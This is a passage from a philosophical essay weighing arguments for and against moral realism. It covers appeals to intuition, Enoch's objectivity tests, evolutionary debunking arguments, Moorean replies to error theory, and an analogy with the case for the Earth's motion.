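Professional philosophers lean the other way from Pölzler and Wright's participants. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 5 per cent of 1,024 respondents chose error theory. Philosophers split almost evenly over whether aesthetic value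 is objective, so they don't favour objectivity everywhere. But they reported what they believe after studying the arguments, which may differ from how things seem to them.

The appearance that torture is wrong is therefore far more common than the appearance that it is objectively wrong. Huemer's principle justifies a claim only for people to whom it seems true, so someone to whom torture seems wrong, but not objectively wrong, has no seeming of their own that favours realism. The appearance of being at rest was different, because practically everyone who stood in a field had it.

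### The argument from appearance

For people who do have the appearance, the realist's argument is short.

1. If something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it, unless there is a defeater.
2. It seems to them that torturing someone for fun is wrong, and would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it.
3. There is no defeater for this appearance.
4. So they have some justification for believing that torture is objectively wrong.

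Huemer thinks the justification is very strong. In *Ethical Intuitionism* he considers an argument for nihilism, the claim that nothing is good, bad, right or wrong. According to this argument, if anything were good, every rational being would necessarily have a motive to pursue it. But nothing could motivate every rational being in that way, so nothing is good. Huemer instead starts from the claim that nihilism is false and concludes that at least one of the argument's premises is false.

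1. A nuclear war would be bad.
2. Enjoyment is sometimes better than excruciating pain.
3. So good and bad exist.
4. So either they need not motivate every rational being, or something can.

A nihilist may object that Huemer assumes what nihilists deny. He answers that the nihilist's premises, taken together, equally assume what realists deny. Both arguments are valid, so people should prefer the one with the more obvious premises. Huemer finds the claim that enjoyment is better than excruciating pain far more obvious than the claim that nothing could motivate every rational being.

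This is a good reply to nihilism, but it doesn't establish realism. A subjectivist can agree that nuclear war would be bad and that enjoyment is better than agony. To show that value is objective, a realist has to show that such claims can be true only if they are true independently of attitudes.

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch offers three tests. One uses a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke works because spinach is bad for the child only in that he dislikes it. It isn't funny when someone is glad they didn't grow up in the Middle Ages, because they would have had false beliefs about the Earth, or in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery.

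Another test is what disagreement feels like. To Enoch, arguing about abortion feels like arguing about the causes of global warming, not about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate. The last test is to consider what would be true if people's attitudes changed. Top hats would be in fashion if everyone wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks sex discrimination would likewise still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

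Enoch admits that the tests show only that morality "aspires to objectivity". Many religious believers would say that their doctrines would remain true if nobody believed them, but this doesn't refute atheism. To reach realism, Enoch also needs the premise that some moral judgments are true. Error theorists accept that morality aspires to objectivity but reject this premise. Subjectivists accept the premise, so they have to find a flaw in the tests.

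They have a fairly good answer to the question about discrimination. Someone who hates cruelty hates it in imagined societies as well as real ones, including societies where they would have learned to enjoy it. When such a person asks whether discrimination would be wrong if everyone approved of it, they judge the imagined society by the values they actually have. Their answer shows that they apply those values even to societies that don't share them, but not whether the values depend on attitudes. The child's dislike of spinach is different, because he doesn't mind if people who enjoy spinach eat it.

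### Does the appearance count for anything?

Pölzler credits the philosopher Don Loeb, who is also one of its main critics, with naming this reasoning "the argument from moral experience". Loeb points out that people say "chocolate is better than vanilla" as though stating a fact, without supposing that there are objective facts about flavour. Even if people do treat morality as a search for facts, there might be none to find, just as people may pray to a god who doesn't exist.

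Loeb also rejects the principle that a seeming gives some justification. Suppose it just seems to someone that the next lottery number will be even. Loeb thinks this gives them no reason to expect an even number, because nothing connects the impression with the draw. Huemer could reply, as he does about the walnut tree, that such a person knows hunches about lotteries are worthless and therefore has a defeater. But this raises the question of whether moral intuitions are any better connected with what they are about.

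Some realists fear that distrusting appearances in ethics would force them to distrust their eyes as well. Loeb answers that people could presume perception and memory are reliable without presuming the same of every seeming. That would avoid scepticism about tables and chairs while leaving open whether there are moral facts.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-realism vs. Realism*, the anti-realist Richard Joyce observes that most people would guess that a rock dropped from the top of a moving ship's mast lands behind the mast. Physicists ignore such guesses when they work out where the rock will land, and he sees no reason for philosophers to treat popular intuitions about morality with more respect.

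Physicists can ignore the popular expectation because they have a well-tested theory of motion. Before Gassendi had stones dropped from a galley, someone who had never seen it done could reasonably have given the expectation some weight. So Joyce's comparison shows that good evidence can make an intuition irrelevant, but not that the intuition was worthless to start with.

He makes a better point by separating the weight an intuition has before anyone examines it from the weight it has afterwards. Suppose the appearance of objective value starts with some weight, and an anti-realist then explains it without assuming that objective value exists. Torture may still seem objectively wrong, but a realist can't keep citing this as a new objection and has to find a fault in the explanation.

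### Explanations that leave out objective value

J. L. Mackie, who gave error theory its best-known defence in 1977, thought that people project their attitudes onto the world. Someone disgusted by a fungus may come to think of foulness as a property of the fungus. Similarly, he suggested, people who want others to act in certain ways come to think that those actions are required in themselves. They also have a motive to think so, since a requirement that doesn't depend on anybody's wishes carries more authority. Joyce notes that if Mackie's theory is true, it will seem false, because people who project their attitudes feel that they are detecting something outside themselves.

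Harman's example of the burning cat supports a similar conclusion, since upbringing and feelings seem enough to explain why people judge the act wrong. Realists then need some other reason to expect such judgments to match the facts.

Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution makes such a reason hard to find. Natural selection favoured people who cared for their children, returned favours and punished cheats, and so greatly influenced what people value. Realists can say that natural selection had nothing to do with the objective truth about value, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had pushed people towards that truth. Or they can say that people evolved to recognise the truth because recognising it helped them to reproduce. Street thinks this is bad science, because caring for children helps parents pass on their genes whether or not they objectively ought to do it. She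 still thinks some things are valuable, but concludes that their value depends on attitudes.

Joyce's version is specifically about the appearance of objectivity. People who keep promises usually do better in the long run, but breaking one is often tempting. Someone who thinks a promise is binding whatever they want may resist temptation better than someone who only calculates the benefits. If so, natural selection could have favoured a sense of objective obligation even if there were no objective obligations.

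The evidence that people evolved to care for relatives and cooperate is much better than the evidence for this last step. Love is enough to make parents feed their child, without any thought that doing so is objectively right. Pölzler and Wright's results also fit poorly with Joyce's explanation. If a sense of objectivity evolved because it helps people cooperate, it is surprising that so few participants endorsed objectivity when asked. Perhaps they had the feeling but denied it on reflection. Or philosophers and religious traditions may have taught people to think of morality as objective. That explanation would differ from Joyce's, but it wouldn't require objective value to exist either.

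### Would the same argument discredit mathematics?

Two writers argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. Matthew Adelstein, in *Debate*, defends realism by appealing to appearances. He is more confident that torturing babies is wrong than that there is a table in front of him, because he thinks he is more likely to be hallucinating than to be mistaken about torture. He points out that someone could also tell an evolutionary story about the belief that contradictions are never true. People would not give up that belief because of that story, so he sees no reason to give up the belief that torture is wrong.

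Birnbaum (2025), in *Morality Isn't Objective*, replies that intuitions about objective value differ from those about logic and mathematics. An animal that thought a tree could both contain a leopard and not contain one would soon be in danger, so natural selection favored being right about contradictions. There was no similar pressure to be right about objective value. People can also check mathematical beliefs against experience, and they would have reason to doubt their arithmetic if bridges and predictions that relied on it kept failing.

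Adelstein answers that evolution made people intelligent, and that they then used their intelligence to discover many kinds of truths, including ones their ancestors didn't need to know, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He adds that some moral intuitions also have no obvious survival advantage, such as the intuition that "better than" is transitive, or that distant people matter as much as nearby ones.

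The example of prime numbers shows that people can learn things that natural selection never rewarded them for knowing. But they learn about primes by proof from simple claims about numbers, many of which they can check by counting. Nobody has a comparable way to check the starting points of ethics. Transitivity doesn't help realists much either, because it only constrains how judgments of better and worse fit together. Someone could accept it for ice cream flavours even if one is better than another only because they like it more. Concern for distant strangers is a better example for realists, though Birnbaum suspects that religion and other accidents of history explain it.

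Adelstein also describes people whose aims seem foolish whatever they want, such as someone who wants to eat a car, knowing that it will be painful and bring no enjoyment. If all reasons depend on a person's desires, he argues, this person isn't making a mistake. Birnbaum accepts this kind of conclusion. In an example from Derek Parfit, a man doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a Tuesday, so he chooses agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Birnbaum doesn't think the man is irrational if he really is indifferent, and suspects that people who disagree are imagining someone with ordinary preferences.

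That may be part of the explanation. But in Birnbaum's example the man also screams with regret during the operation, and it is hard to imagine agony that someone doesn't mind at the time. It seems fair to call the man foolish for ignoring what he will soon want very badly. A subjectivist can call him foolish too, by counting future desires as well as present ones, so the example doesn't require objective value.

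### Could a further fact connect survival with value?

Some realists try to show that evolution would lead people towards moral truth without any coincidence. Natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive, such as the belief that parents should protect their children. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of these beliefs are true, even though people didn't acquire them *because* they were true. The goodness of survival would help justify these beliefs, as the Earth's rotation helps justify the belief that the Sun will rise tomorrow. David Enoch proposed an explanation of this kind in 2011, and other realists start from the badness of pain or from human rights.

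The obvious objection is that this defends moral beliefs by assuming a moral claim. Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, thinks the debate over whether realists may do this has reached a stalemate. Realists can point out that nobody could defend trusting eyesight without relying on something they had seen.

People who use their eyes to test their eyes sometimes discover errors, as when they measure the Müller-Lyer lines, whereas the argument from survival would vindicate almost any creature that used it. Charles Darwin remarked that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Intelligent bees could say that the success of the hive is good, that evolution favoured beliefs that served the hive, and that their beliefs about brothers are therefore mostly true. An argument that works equally well for people and for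 these bees does little to show that either has found the truth. It does show that realism is consistent with evolution, and a person who already has strong grounds for thinking survival good may reasonably use it.

### Is it more certain that burning people is wrong?

Sampson thinks realists can reject error theory without winning the argument about evolution. He starts from the claim that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to burn someone alive for the light to read by. It follows that there is at least one moral truth, so error theory is false. This is a Moorean argument, so its strength depends on whether the claim about burning is more credible than the opposing premises.

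The philosopher Jonas Olson, one of Sampson's targets, argues that some moral facts would have to count in favour of certain actions whatever anyone wants, and that such facts would be too strange to believe in. He calls their strangeness "metaphysical bedrock", meaning that he can't give a further argument for it. Sampson replies that hardly anybody doubts that burning people for light is wrong, whereas philosophers disagree about both of Olson's premises.

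Olson answers that evolution explains why the claim about burning seems so credible. Sampson objects that able philosophers also disagree about whether evolutionary arguments succeed. He thinks an argument that depends on such a disputed question can't overcome the moral claim's "enormous head start".

A debunking argument would do more than this suggests if it worked. The head start comes from how strongly the claim about burning strikes people, and the explanation is supposed to show that it would strike them just as strongly whether or not it was true. If someone thought in advance that the claim could easily seem true even if it was false, White's ceiling limits how confident they can become that burning people is objectively wrong, however obvious it seems. Disagreement about whether the debunking argument works is a reason to give it only partial weight, but that can be enough to lower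 a very high level of confidence.

Sampson also has an argument that avoids moral claims. If someone vividly remembers having toast for breakfast, they have a reason to believe they had it. So there is at least one truth about what people have reason to do or believe, which is a problem for error theorists who, like Olson, deny that there are any such objective reasons. Joyce's kind of explanation seems less plausible here, since people are seldom tempted to believe things they know are contrary to their evidence. But someone could reply that a memory is a reason for belief because it makes the belief more likely to be true, and that this is an ordinary fact about memory. If that is all "a reason" means, the example doesn't show that anything has objective authority over people.

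Sampson deals more easily with two other debunking explanations. Bart Streumer holds that nobody can believe an error theory covering all reasons, since anyone who believed it would also have to believe that there was no reason to believe it. He thinks this is why claims that conflict with the theory seem so credible. Sampson replies that being unable to believe a theory doesn't explain why someone feels certain that burning people is wrong. The second explanation is that people accept moral claims because the alternative would upset them. Sampson points out that feelings can also lead people to reject moral claims, since some philosophers would be relieved to find that they have no duty to give away their money, or enjoy debunking what others cherish.

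His main argument against error theory is still strong. But like Huemer's, it doesn't rule out subjectivism. If burning people for light is wrong, then a premise of the argument for error theory must be false, and it might be the claim that wrongness has to be objective.

### How the case compares with the Earth

#### Would value seem objective anyway?

Newtonian physics implies that people on a moving Earth will feel at rest. Anti-realists think they can predict the appearance of objective value just as well, since people who project their attitudes, or who evolved to feel bound by obligations, would take value to be objective whether or not it was. Realists answer that this explains why people dislike torture, but not why its wrongness seems independent of everyone's attitudes.

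The realists are right that the prediction is less secure, because nobody can derive the appearance of objective value from psychology or biology the way physicists can derive the feeling of rest. Suppose someone starts with 0.50 confidence that torture is objectively wrong, and that it would seem objectively wrong to them with probability 0.9 if it were. If it would seem that way with probability 0.8 even if it weren't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the appearance should raise their confidence only to 0.53. If that second probability is 0.3 instead, the ratio is 3, and their confidence should rise to 0.75.

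Realists also have to justify the figure of 0.9. A still Earth would certainly have felt still, but it isn't clear that objective wrongness would be apparent to anyone. Realists who can't explain how people detect it have no good reason to say that realism predicts the appearance of objective value better than its rivals.

#### Is there independent support for the rival?

Astronomers had evidence for the Earth's motion that didn't depend on explaining away the feeling of rest, including Newton's theory of gravity and Bradley's discovery of aberration. Anti-realists offer three considerations of their own. Their theories are simpler, because they don't add objective values to the world. Objective values would be very unlike anything scientists study. And people disagree about morality in ways nobody knows how to settle, which Birnbaum compares to disagreeing about whether chocolate is the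 best flavour.

Realists are not persuaded that strangeness or disagreement counts against objective value. Adelstein thinks the world already contains many strange things that aren't physical, such as the fact that there *couldn't* be a married bachelor. Enoch observes that philosophers disagree just as persistently about whether disagreement undermines objectivity. If persistent disagreement showed that a subject has no objective truths, there would be no objective truth about that question either. He also suggests that self-interest explains some moral disagreement, for example when the rich favour property rights and the poor favour the welfare state.

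The anti-realists' preference for simplicity has some force, because people rely on such preferences in science, as Rinard argues about relativity. But simplicity is useful mainly for choosing between theories that explain the evidence equally well, and the dispute is over whether anti-realism explains everything that needs explaining. The claim that objective values would be too strange is an intuition, and fewer people share it than share the intuition that torture is wrong. None of this is nearly as strong as what Newton and Bradley provided. Evolutionary theory has overwhelming support, but it supports an account of how people came to have moral beliefs, not the claim that there is no objective value.

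#### Could anything except intuition check the answer?

People could test Galileo's ideas by dropping stones on ships, and later by measuring the positions of stars. But no known observation would depend on whether torture is objectively wrong. Anti-realists see this as a reason to distrust moral intuitions, because people can't learn when those intuitions mislead them. Realists reply that mathematicians don't test theorems by experiment either, and that it would be unfair to demand more of ethics.

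Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, describes a related puzzle. Suppose biologists find evidence that fish feel intense pain when caught. If causing unnecessary pain is wrong, this finding conflicts with the common belief that eating fish is permissible. People may change their minds about eating fish, but nobody treats the moral belief as evidence against the finding. If moral intuitions were a good source of objective facts, it would be odd that they never count as evidence about what fish feel.

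Anti-realists can explain this by saying that moral judgments aren't a trustworthy source of objective facts. Barber, a realist by inclination, thinks realists can explain it too, but only if they base their moral beliefs on general theory, not on reactions to particular cases. That would weaken the argument from appearance, which relies heavily on cases such as torture. But part of the explanation may be more ordinary. Many people think it permissible to eat fish because they assume fish don't suffer much, so using the moral belief as evidence for the assumption would be circular.

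Birnbaum proposes a test that doesn't rely on anyone's present intuitions. If reason can discover moral facts, agents, including AIs, should come to agree about them as they become more intelligent. He would be surprised if they did agree. Either result would be hard to interpret, since agents might agree only because they had learned from the same people, and intelligent agents might disagree about something true.

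A person who believes in objective value mainly because it seems real is in much the same position as someone who had read Galileo's argument about the ship but lived before Newton. They have a reason to rely less on the appearance, but no comparable reason to accept a rival theory. Their reason is weaker than the one Galileo gave, because nobody has tested Mackie's and Joyce's explanations as directly as Gassendi tested the falling stone. They can remain as sure as before that torture is wrong, but they should be less sure that its wrongness is objective.
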